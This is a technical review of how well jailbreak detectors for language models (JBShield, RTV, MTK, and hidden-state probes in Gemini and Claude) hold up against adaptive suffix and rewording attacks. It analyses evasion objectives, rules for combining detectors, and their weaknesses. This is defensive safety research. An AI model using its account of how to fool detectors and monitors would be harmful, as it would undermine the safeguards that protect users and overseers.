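The toxic-only attack worked even though its objective had no term for making the model comply. The toxic signal probably overlaps with the features that make the model refuse, so lowering the signal also weakens the refusal. The reverse happened with the Circuit Breakers model, where a suffix optimized only to jailbreak the model also evaded many of the probes.

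Recalibrating JBShield did not stop the attack. Derya and Sunar refitted it with between 10 and 50 prompts per class and repeated the final attack each time. The success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, and using more prompts did not consistently lower it. Every suffix still suppressed the toxic signal while triggering the jailbreak signal.

### The combination rule

In the earlier notation, an attacker facing the either-flag rule needs a reachable state that leads to harmful output ($R \cap H$) and that both the probe and the anomaly detector pass ($P \cap A$). Under the both-flag rule, the attacker needs only a state in

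$$R \cap H \cap (P \cup A).$$

If an input is flagged only when both the probe and the anomaly detector flag it, an attack that evades either one also evades the pair. Attacks that Bailey and colleagues have already demonstrated would defeat this combination.

The both-flag rule does produce fewer false alarms. If two detectors make independent mistakes, each can flag 10% of benign traffic and both will flag the same input only 1% of the time. To keep that 1% rate under the either-flag rule, each detector can flag only about 0.5%. For a score that follows a bell curve on benign text, those thresholds are 1.28 and 2.58 standard deviations above the benign mean. An attacker facing the both-flag rule has to control only one score, but must push it about 1.3 standard deviations lower than the either-flag rule requires. The lower thresholds may well make the both-flag rule better against ordinary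 jailbreaks, but an attacker with an optimizer can usually lower one score by that much without great difficulty.

A rule that flags an input when either signal fires would have caught all 88 suffixes from the final attack on JBShield, because the jailbreak signal fired on every one. It would probably have caught nearly all the suffixes from the equal-weight runs too, because the detections in each run add up to exactly the number of suffixes. The percentages correspond to 72 toxic and 27 jailbreak detections among 99 suffixes in the smaller-weight run, and 71 and 27 among 98 in the other.

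These totals are consistent with each suffix triggering exactly one signal, but they don't prove it. They would be the same if five suffixes had triggered both signals and five had triggered neither. Suffixes that trigger both should be rare, since the search was supposed to continue while both signals fired, but one of the 82 suffixes in the run that weighted the toxic signal double did trigger both. The stopping rule also limits what the totals can show, because a search that stops when one signal goes quiet will tend to leave the other on, even if a longer search could have silenced it.

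Derya and Sunar did not design an attack against the either-flag version. Their proposal, RTV, applies one threshold to one distance, so it doesn't need a rule for combining two signals. Neither paper reports how often each JBShield signal fires on ordinary benign prompts, which an operator would need to know before changing the rule.

The either-flag rule probably has a high false-alarm rate. The developers set the jailbreak threshold using jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, so nothing in the calibration keeps benign prompts below it. They also took 850 jailbreak prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they count 793 of these as triggering only the jailbreak signal and the other 57 as triggering the toxic signal, so the either-flag rule would flag all 850. This shows that the jailbreak signal alone doesn't reliably indicate harm,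 but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on normal traffic, because few ordinary users wrap a harmless question in a jailbreak template.

JBShield has a second component that edits the model's hidden states instead of blocking the prompt. It adds the toxic direction to strengthen the model's caution and subtracts the jailbreak direction to weaken the attack. According to Derya and Sunar, each edit depends only on its own signal. Against the final attack, this component reduced the success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%, so acting on the jailbreak signal alone seems to have stopped some attacks that the detector let through. However, *JBShield* describes the edits as starting only after both signals fire, which is hard to reconcile with Derya and Sunar's account.

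A defence can also contain a both-flag rule that isn't described as one. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defence that added protective instructions to a prompt only if a classifier marked it as risky. The defence therefore stopped an attack only if the classifier flagged it and the instructions worked. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

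Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the instructions to every prompt and had the model review each reply before releasing it. The success rate of a fixed set of attack prompts fell from 26.3% to 9.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.7% to 4.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the advantage over a single input defence came from reviewing the reply rather than from the change of rule. The defended models also refused more safe questions that sound dangerous than the undefended models did, with refusals rising from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. An attacker with ten attempts per request still succeeded on 45.0% of requests to the defended Qwen model.

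Their results also show why a second defence of the same kind may add little protection. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that an adaptive attacker got past one instruction-based defence also got past another, presumably because both depend on the model continuing to obey an added instruction.

### Two text classifiers in one objective

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the most direct joint test on language classifiers. The classifiers score how unsafe a prompt is from its text, not from a chat model's hidden states. An attack counts as successful if they score the prompt as safe, whether or not any model would answer it. In the notation above, the experiment tests whether two detectors pass overlapping regions, but leaves out $H$.

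Leong first tested attacks on a single classifier. Of 100 harmful prompts with suffixes optimized against it, 49 received a safe score. Leong then compared that classifier's score with a second classifier's and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than in 95% of clean cases. The alarm caught 37 of the 49 when the second classifier was Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, and 46 when it was a smaller classifier called Text-Moderation. Using both alarms together caught 48, and adding a third classifier caught no more.

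Random suffixes of the same length triggered the Llama Guard comparison only 6 times in 49, so gibberish alone doesn't explain the alarms. Tuning a suffix to one classifier evidently changes that classifier's score in a way the others don't share. But Leong points out that the 48 of 49 figure overstates what an operator would get, because the thresholds stayed the same as classifiers were added. With two comparisons that each flag 5% of clean prompts, the combined false-alarm rate could reach 10%.

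For the joint test, Leong minimized an equally weighted sum of two classifiers' scores. After the attack, both classifiers scored 11 of the 20 prompts as safe. However, the target classifier had already scored seven of the 20 as safe before the attack, and five of the 11 successes were among those seven. Both classifiers had initially flagged the other 13 prompts, and six of these passed both after the attack. In a separate run that targeted only one classifier, one of six such prompts passed both.

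The joint attack had a higher success rate (6 of 13) than the other attack (1 of 6), as expected, but the samples are tiny. If the two kinds of attack were equally effective, a gap at least this favourable to the joint attack would appear about one time in four. The 95% interval for the joint attack's success rate is about 23% to 71%.

The classifiers in this test were snapshots of one model at different points in its training, which should make them unusually easy to fool together. But the attack was flawed. It chose candidate tokens by combining gradients from both classifiers as if the classifiers represented tokens with the same vectors, which they may not. Leong warns that a correctly built joint attack may therefore do better than these failures suggest. Running the search four times as long on the first ten prompts did not help with the three where the attack had failed.

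Leong also tested 50 suffixes that had fooled the original target classifier on Llama Guard, and none fooled it. Leong did not attack both classifiers jointly, so this result is reassuring only against an attacker who doesn't know about Llama Guard.

### An objective that defeats itself

Another of Leong's experiments shows how easily a weakness in the attack can pass for a strength of the defence. Here the attacker tried to lower the target classifier's score $f_1$ while keeping it close to the second classifier's score $f_2$, so that a disagreement alarm would stay quiet:

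$$f_1 + \lambda\,(f_2 - f_1)^2$$

Suppose the second classifier gives the prompt the maximum unsafe score, $f_2 = 1$, and the search can't lower it. Setting the derivative with respect to $f_1$ to zero gives a gap of $f_2 - f_1 = 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the optimal value of $f_1$ is 0.75. The target classifier flags anything above 0.5, so even a perfect optimizer would stop at a prompt that the target still blocks.

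The experiment matched this calculation well. The target still flagged 14 of 20 prompts at the end, and its score for nine of those was between 0.745 and 0.758. The attacker's penalty rewarded agreement between the classifiers even when both classified the prompt as unsafe, so the 70% block rate alone doesn't show that two classifiers are hard to fool together. On a second pair of snapshots, the same objective left only three of ten prompts blocked, all with gaps close to 0.25.

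This failure differs from the one in the JBShield runs, where the search stopped too early. But in both cases, the success rate depended on a choice that another attacker could make differently. An attack on a probe and an anomaly detector could go wrong in either way.

### A hidden-state probe and a text classifier

The prompt-injection test in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* is closer to combining a harmfulness probe with an activation anomaly detector, because it uses a probe that reads hidden states and a text classifier that works quite differently. A suffix optimized against the probe cut the probe's recall to 47.5% but left the classifier's almost unchanged, at 60%. If the two detectors missed injections independently, 21% would have passed both, but the paper does not report the overlap.

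The attacker targeted only the probe, and the search appears to have been weak. In a related experiment, the researchers used the same kind of search to find a suffix that would make the model more likely to obey injected instructions, but the model obeyed 10% of the injections with the suffix and 28% without it. Such a search is not a good measure of what a capable attacker could do, and its weakness may partly explain why the probe still had 47.5% recall.

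### When a second signal makes the attack harder

A second signal makes evasion harder if lowering the first signal tends to raise the second, and if either one alone can block the prompt. JBShield's signals meet the first condition. When Derya and Sunar targeted only the toxic signal, its score fell and the jailbreak score rose sharply. The definitions of the two scores suggest why. The toxic score falls as a state moves away from the harmful requests, and the jailbreak score rises as a state moves away from them in the direction that known jailbreaks take. To keep both scores low, an attacker would have to move the state away from the harmful requests in a different direction. Requiring both signals to flag a prompt loses this advantage, because the attacker can ignore whichever score rises.

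A probe and an anomaly detector do not inherently conflict in this way. In the Gaussian example, reducing a high probe score to an ordinary benign value also slightly reduces the Mahalanobis distance. Any conflict must come from what the model needs to write the harmful reply.

Two detectors that are usable together cannot conflict completely, because ordinary benign prompts have to pass both. Nobody has reported whether benign prompts pass both of JBShield's signals. They may not, because they are also far from the harmful requests, possibly in much the same direction as successful jailbreaks. The signals would then conflict, but an operator could not use that conflict without blocking a large share of harmless requests.

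## Anomaly scores computed across several layers, tested under adaptive attack

If attackers can make raw hidden states look ordinary, a defender can measure something else, as two detectors from 2026 do. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), by Derya and Sunar, reduces each prompt to 15 numbers that track the model's tendency to refuse across three layers. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), by Zhang and colleagues, records at every layer whether a prompt's nearest neighbours are benign or malicious. Both need examples of harmful requests as well as benign ones, so neither is a pure anomaly detector. The developers attacked their own detectors with full knowledge of how they work, and report that few attacks succeeded.

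### RTV's 15-number profile

RTV relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Adding that direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Optimized suffixes work partly by suppressing it. At layer $l$, the defender computes the direction as

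$$r_l = \mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{harmless}},$$

the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. A mean-difference probe uses the same vector.

For each new prompt, RTV takes the cosine similarity between $r_l$ and the hidden state at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for each of the last five tokens. The 15 results form the prompt's profile. Derya and Sunar fitted one shrunken Gaussian to the profiles of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 harmful prompts. The score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances:

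$$M = \min(d_{\text{harmless}},\, d_{\text{harmful}})$$

RTV flags a prompt when $M$ exceeds a threshold, meaning that the prompt resembles neither group. It is designed to let plainly worded harmful requests through, because the model normally refuses those by itself.

Using so few numbers makes the detector much more sensitive along the directions it measures. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 5 benign standard deviations along one direction triggered the alarm only 2% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. In 15 dimensions, the same shift would trigger it about 79% of the time. But RTV ignores everything else in the hidden states, which contain 61,440 numbers across three layers and five positions. An attacker who makes the 15 similarities look normal can change the rest freely.

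Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield. These prompts had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts. RTV caught all 164 at a 5% false positive rate and 133 of them (81%) at a 1% rate.

These results are good, but the test favoured the detector. The design, including the choice of layer 32, was based on the same attack used to test it. The thresholds also appear to come from the test prompts, because the false-alarm rates for harmless and harmful test prompts average exactly 5% at every calibration size. In the main configuration, RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones, so an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would see a false-alarm rate closer to 7%. The 1% threshold depends on only two of the 200 test prompts.

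Reading several layers made only a small difference. The detector caught 97.6% of the attacks using layer 18 alone and 95.1% using layer 32 alone. Using all three layers but only the last token, it caught 92.7%, so the extra token positions helped at least as much as the extra layers. Derya and Sunar did not run their adaptive attacks on a single-layer version, so their results don't show whether the other layers help when the attacker knows about them.

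RTV performed unevenly across nine ordinary kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the share detected among 50 prompts of each kind, with RTV at the 5% threshold.

| Attack | How it disguises the request | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites it as fluent text | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm evolves a readable template around it | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | A search adds an optimized token suffix | 98% | 88% |
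| IJP | Jailbreak prompts that people posted online | 91% | 96% |
| SAA | A hand-written template plus a searched suffix | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu, Base64 | Splitting, hinting at, translating or encoding it | 97–99% | 100% |

The comparison favours JBShield, which was given 30 examples of each attack and told which attack was being used. Even so, RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts and 28% of the AutoDAN prompts, none of which were designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar attribute this to fluent prompts producing profiles close to those of harmless ones.

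A supervised probe could fill much of this gap. Bailey and colleagues built a logistic-regression probe that reads the model's reply, and it caught nearly all jailbreaks of both kinds on the same model at a stricter false-positive rate. RTV and a probe like this therefore seem like a sensible pair for ordinary jailbreaks.

### Does suppressing refusal conflict with looking harmless?

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV resists adaptive attack because most prompts cannot both jailbreak the model and evade RTV. To jailbreak the model, an attacker has to suppress refusal, which they say lowers the similarity to the refusal direction at layer 18. Evading RTV means reproducing the profile of a harmless prompt, which they say requires a positive similarity at that layer.

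The argument seems to rest on a sign error. By the definition above, $r_l$ points from harmless to harmful, so the average harmful state must lie further along it than the average harmless state, by the length of $r_l$. But the paper's plots show positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, so they must use the opposite direction. Under that convention, suppressing refusal means *raising* the similarity, which moves a harmful prompt toward the profile of harmless prompts, which the model doesn't refuse.

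The plots fit this reading. At layer 18, the attacked prompts have similarities near zero, partway from the harmful group to the harmless one. Pushing them further in the same direction would make them look more harmless at that layer, at least until they moved past the harmless group.

The attack is still difficult because it requires precision. All 15 numbers have to fit together, and by layer 32 the attacked prompts had drifted back toward the harmful group. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect: even when a suffix suppresses the final refusal signal, a sparse pattern of refusal-related activity often persists earlier in the computation. A suffix may therefore have to control several stages of processing at once, which makes the search harder but does not make the attacker's goals incompatible.

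### The adaptive attacks on RTV

Derya and Sunar tried two attacks, each on 100 requests with up to 600 search steps per request. The first minimizes

$$-\cos(r_{18}, h_{18}) + \frac{\lambda}{d_{\text{harmless}}^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is meant to suppress refusal and the second to bring the profile closer to the harmless group. The second attack also suppresses refusal at layer 32. They obtained harmful output without triggering RTV on 4 and 7 requests respectively.

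With 7 successes in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. A bigger problem is that the evasion term in the objective, as printed, shrinks as the distance grows, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away from the harmless group. This may be another misprint, like the reversed signs in the paper's formula for attacking JBShield.

Correcting the sign would not help much, though, because the term is small. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, moving a prompt from a distance of 7.1 to the threshold of 4.71 changes the term by about 0.0025, while the cosine it is traded off against can vary from −1 to 1. The term would have done almost nothing to steer the search toward evading RTV, whichever sign the code used.

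The choice of weight also suggests that the evasion term was not helping. Derya and Sunar tried five weights between 0.1 and 5 on 20 requests, and the smallest gave the highest success rate. If their code matches the formula, the 7% mostly measures how often a suffix that suppresses refusal happens to pass RTV during a long search. This test can't show whether a well-built attack would do much better or the detector would hold.

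The claim that attacking RTV takes 13 times as many steps as attacking JBShield also needs adjusting. It compares averages of 514.5 and 39.6 steps. But 12 of the 100 requests in the JBShield run produced no suffix, and a failed search uses all 600 steps. Those failures alone would bring the average to 72, so the 39.6 evidently excludes them. Including them gives an average of about 107 and a ratio of roughly five. Successful searches against RTV with the stronger attack averaged 181 steps, which is also about five times 39.6.

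Derya and Sunar also point out that all 11 suffixes that evaded RTV jailbroke the model, and conclude that evasion is the harder part. It clearly was for these attacks, but this isn't evidence that looking harmless interferes with jailbreaking. If it did, some of the 11 suffixes should have led to refusals. About 95% of all the suffixes jailbroke the model, so 11 out of 11 would happen 57% of the time even if evasion and jailbreaking were unrelated.

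Both attacks aimed at the harmless group, although RTV also passes prompts that resemble the harmful group. To exploit this, an attacker would need the model to comply with a prompt whose last few tokens look like those of a request it refuses. Such compliance may be rare, but Derya and Sunar did not test it.

### MTK's neighbour ranks

MTK uses the order of the distances between hidden states and discards the distances themselves. The defender stores the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer for 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. For a new prompt, MTK sorts each layer's 1,600 stored states by their distance from the new prompt's state and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones.

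If the ten nearest states are all benign, their ranks run from 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 50 malicious states are closer than any benign one and the next ten are benign, those ten rank 51 to 60 and the average is 55.5. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt yields 32 averages, which Zhang and colleagues call its trajectory.

Their idea is that a jailbreak should resemble malicious prompts at some point in the model, because it contains a harmful request, but has to end up in a state from which the model complies. In their plots of AutoDAN jailbreaks, the prompts lean toward the malicious examples around layers 16 to 20 and move toward the benign ones after about layer 22. Ordinary benign prompts stay near other benign prompts throughout.

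An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then scores the trajectory. It builds many random trees, each of which splits the data at random values of randomly chosen entries. An unusual trajectory tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short average path means a high anomaly score. Zhang and colleagues use 500 trees and train the forest on benign trajectories only.

They tested MTK on ten kinds of jailbreak and four models, without using any jailbreaks in training. Its AUROC averaged 0.940, with a low of 0.835 for SAA on Vicuna-7B, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. It did well on the fluent attacks that RTV often missed, with an AUROC of at least 0.92 for PAIR and AutoDAN on every model. RTV's figures are recall at one threshold, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

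AdvBench supplied the harmful requests behind these jailbreaks and 100 of the 800 malicious reference prompts. This overlap may help MTK, because a jailbreak built around a stored request should be close to it. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B with other reference collections, the AUROC averaged 0.880 and fell as low as 0.818. Some combinations without AdvBench did as well as those with it, so the overlap can't explain most of the performance.

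### MTK and four earlier detectors under adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK and four earlier detectors with optimized token suffixes, setting each detector to flag about 5% of benign prompts. Each attack combined the usual jailbreak objective with a term for evading the detector. The joint rate in the table is the share of attempts that jailbreak the model multiplied by the share the detector misses.

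| Detector | What it measures | Jailbreaks / caught / joint rate, Llama-2-7B | Jailbreaks / caught / joint rate, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a pattern associated with refusal | 81% / 4% / 78% | 90% / 0% / 90% |
| SaP | Whether the state at one layer lies inside a learned safe region | 62% / 0% / 62% | 92% / 0% / 92% |
| HSF | A small neural classifier's score for the last layer | 67% / 28% / 48% | 90% / 0% / 90% |
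| GradSafe | Similarity between the prompt's gradients and those of unsafe prompts | 57% / 12% / 50% | 81% / 0% / 81% |
| Average of these four | | Joint rate 60% | Joint rate 88% |
| MTK | Ranks of the nearest benign neighbours at every layer | 72% / 76% / 17% | 88% / 85% / 13% |

MTK's advantage holds however jailbreaking and evasion are related, so it does not depend on multiplying the two rates. On Llama-2-7B, MTK missed 24% of attacks, so at most 24% can have both jailbroken the model and evaded detection. For HSF, the most resistant of the other four, the jailbreak and evasion rates imply that at least 39% did both.

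Monitoring many layers does not protect a detector if the attacker can lower its score at all of them. Zhang and colleagues say the other detectors failed because they relied on a single layer or a fixed set of layers, but HiddenDetect, which they ran on layers 16 to 29, caught almost nothing. An attack on image classifiers in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) targeted two layers at once and reduced every Mahalanobis detector tested to 0% detection, with no loss of attack success.

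The other four scores also differ from MTK's in that they change smoothly with the hidden state, so the attack could include them in its objective. MTK's score depends on ranks, which change only when two neighbours swap places and give no gradient between swaps. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to attack substitutes for MTK's score, and its apparent strength depends on how good those substitutes were.

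### What the substitute objectives measure

The three substitutes use squared distances to the stored prompts, summed over the layers. The first lowers the average distance to all the benign examples, and the second lowers the distance to the nearest benign example at each layer. The third lowers the average distance to the benign examples while raising the average distance to the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues call the third the strongest and use it for the comparison above.

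The third objective is much less specific to MTK than it looks. Write $b$ for a benign stored state, $m$ for a malicious one, and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_m$ for their means. At each layer, expanding the squares gives

$$\text{avg}\,\|h-b\|^2 - \text{avg}\,\|h-m\|^2 = -2\,h^\top(\mu_b-\mu_m) + \text{constant}.$$

The $\|h\|^2$ terms cancel, leaving the score of a mean-difference probe. The objective rewards moving the state as far as possible in the direction from malicious to benign, even if that takes it far from every stored benign prompt. The objective contains no information about which neighbours are nearest.

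The headline result thus tests transfer, since the attack targeted a set of linear probes and MTK then scored the suffixes. MTK's 76% recall is consistent with the tests by Bailey and colleagues, where attacks that evaded a probe did not transfer to an anomaly detector. But it is little evidence of how MTK would perform against an attack that targets the ranks themselves.

The first objective comes closer to an attack on an anomaly detector, because the average squared distance to the benign examples equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. As its weight in the attack rose, MTK's recall on Llama-2-7B eventually collapsed:

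| Weight on the first evasion objective | Jailbreaks | Caught by MTK | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 81% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 86% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 29% | 15% |

At the highest weight, MTK missed 71% of the attacks, so an attacker can imitate a benign trajectory. Jailbreak success also fell, which is the best evidence from either detector that looking harmless to it makes harmful output harder to obtain. Part of the drop may be due to the low weight left for the jailbreak term.

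The second objective failed differently. At weights of 0.3 and above, it jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time, yet MTK caught every attempt. Because it did poorly at both jailbreaking and evasion, the attack's search had broken down rather than reached a difficult trade-off between them.

At a weight of 0.1, however, the second objective achieved the highest joint rate in the sweep, 19%. It also jailbroke the model 75% of the time, against 72% for the setting in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that they chose each detector's setting by its jailbreak rate, so by that rule the main comparison should have reported the 19%, though the difference is small.

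A white-box attacker can also run several attacks on the same request and keep whichever works. Zhang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of objective and weight but don't report the share of requests for which at least one worked. If the outcomes were independent, the joint rates would imply a share of about 90%. Some requests are harder than others, so the outcomes are surely not independent, but a persistent attacker's success rate could still be well above 19%.

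The sweep may also have used very few prompts. Almost all the recall figures for the first and third objectives are multiples of 1/21, such as 71%, 76%, 81% and 95%, which suggests about 21 attacks per setting. Zhang and colleagues report a test set of 500 attacks for the comparison between detectors. For the third objective, recall varies between 76% and 95% as the weight changes, with no clear trend. If the 76% in the main comparison comes from 16 of 21 attacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 92%.

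### An earlier defence based on neighbours

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a defence for image classifiers, shows how much an attack's substitute objective can matter. It classifies an image by its nearest training images at every layer and assigns low confidence to the answer when those neighbours have different labels. Counting neighbours gives no useful gradient, so its developers tested it with a substitute objective, which was to make the first layer's features resemble those of an image from another class.

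Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, repeated that attack on handwritten digits, and the defence still classified 89% correctly. They then changed the attack to use a smooth function of distance at every layer instead of a hard cut-off between neighbours and non-neighbours. With the same limit on changes to each pixel, accuracy fell to 17%. The defence's measure of trust could not detect these images without also rejecting many unaltered ones.

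MTK is in a similar position to the neighbour defence before this attack. Nobody appears to have tried a smooth approximation of the ranks on MTK. The attack would be harder with tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so the fall might be smaller.

Adaptive attackers have also beaten a combination of neighbour ranks and an outlier detector in image models with planted backdoors. The detector, TED, records how a sample ranks among examples of its predicted class at each layer. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng et al., 2025) describes attacks that evaded TED by poisoning the training data so that images containing the backdoor trigger followed more ordinary paths through the layers. The paper restored detection by adding class-specific tracking and giving more weight to informative layers. An attacker who controls training has far more power than one who adds a suffix to a prompt, but the result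 shows that a path through the layers isn't inherently hard to imitate.

### False alarms and stricter thresholds

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests with alarming words. MTK flagged 2% of them while catching 95% of ordinary suffix attacks. The other detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 3% for SaP to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge the request.

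The 2% is lower than MTK's 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary benign prompts, which is odd for requests meant to be difficult. The likely reason is that the test requests and a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts both came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also removed requests that the model refused, reasoning that a detector reading the model's internals could not be expected to pass them. That reasoning is fair, but removing those requests makes the test easier.

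The other detectors also received extra OR-Bench examples. Their false-alarm rates fell, but usually their recall did too. SaP's false-alarm rate dropped from 3% to 1%, while its recall dropped from 73% to 41%. MTK therefore seems to make better use of such examples, although its false-alarm rate on harmless but alarming-sounding requests from an unfamiliar source is unknown.

The threshold, which allows 5% false positives, is loose for deployment. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 76% of attacks, the operator would get about 66 false alarms for every attack caught.

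Stricter thresholds reduce recall even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. MTK caught 93% of ordinary suffix attacks at 5% false positives, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect's recall fell further, from 83% to 52% and then 3%. The prompt-reading logistic-regression probe in the earlier tests did better than either at 1%, though on a different model. Neither RTV's nor MTK's developers report adaptive results at 1%. The attacks' joint success rates would be at least as high at that threshold, because every attack that passes at 5% also passes at 1%.

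### Models, search methods and outside attacks

No independent attack on RTV or MTK appears to have been published. Derya and Sunar say they will release their RTV code after peer review. Rookie143's public *MTK* repository has instructions for running detection but does not mention scripts for the adaptive attacks, so an outsider would have to rebuild the attacks from the formulas.

The developers' tests cover a narrow range of models. The adaptive attacks on RTV used only Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and those on MTK used Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023. RTV's layers were chosen for one 32-layer model and would have to change for another. It is unclear whether attackers have more ways to produce a harmful reply from ordinary-looking states in larger models.

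Every adaptive attack on the two detectors used some version of GCG, a search that swaps suffix tokens a few at a time. The token-suffix tests by Bailey and colleagues showed that failure with one search method is weak evidence of robustness. Embedding suffixes would be a harder test, which Derya and Sunar leave for future work. They note that such attacks have already defeated Gaussian detectors on raw hidden states.

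Developers of related detectors acknowledge the same gap. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks hidden states while the model writes its reply and reports a 95% detection rate, but describes attackers with full access as an open challenge for defences of this type. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a jailbreak's activations among benign neighbours at every layer and still obtain harmful output.

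## Evidence from deployed probes and attack competitions

Nearly all the attacks described so far used the model's weights or the detector's numerical score. Someone trying to misuse a commercial chatbot sees only its replies and refusals. Evidence about this kind of attacker comes from developers' accounts of the probes they run in production, and from contests in which outsiders attack a defended system for prize money. Both sources cover supervised detectors, so they give only indirect evidence about pairing a probe with an anomaly detector.

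Limited access makes an attack harder, but an attacker can learn a lot from being told whether each attempt worked. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), GPT-5 received this kind of feedback while attacking a probe for high-stakes conversations. Its success rate at evading the probe rose from 8% in the first batch to 63.6% in the second half of the run.

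### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These are difficult to monitor for because requests to attack a system often resemble requests to defend one. The probes read activations only from the prompt, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

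The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on other kinds of input. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The selected probe applies this learned weighting within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score from any window.

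| Test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
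| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The long-prompt row shows how badly averaging can fail. These prompts can run to a million tokens, most of them harmless code, so a short malicious request barely changes the mean. Using the score of the highest-scoring window fixes this without any long prompts in the training data. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

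Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language-model classifier in a cascade. The system passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

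Unlike a rule that flags an input if either classifier flags it, a cascade never sends the language model an input that scores below the probe's lower threshold, even if the language model would easily have detected the attack. The second classifier can therefore correct uncertain probe scores but not confidently wrong ones, which are what an attacker tries to produce.

Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each malicious request once, without gradients or scores, and a separate check confirmed that the resulting replies were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these rewritten attacks, as the table shows. The researchers had first built a more elaborate attack that used feedback over several rounds, but found it no better than a single rewrite. Fluent rewording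 can therefore get some harmful requests past a prompt-reading probe even without white-box access.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

Anthropic developed a similar design in a different way. In 2025, it reported that linear probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model with almost no extra computation, but that the probes still needed testing against adaptive attacks. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) described a production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

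Its linear probe reads every layer and scores the reply, in the context of the request, as the model writes it. When the score crosses a threshold, the system calls a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system's verdicts were recorded but did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

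The probe and the text classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. This is consistent with the reason for pairing them, which is that different kinds of detectors make different mistakes. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights on the same exchanges they used to test it, and the attackers had not been trying to beat the combination.

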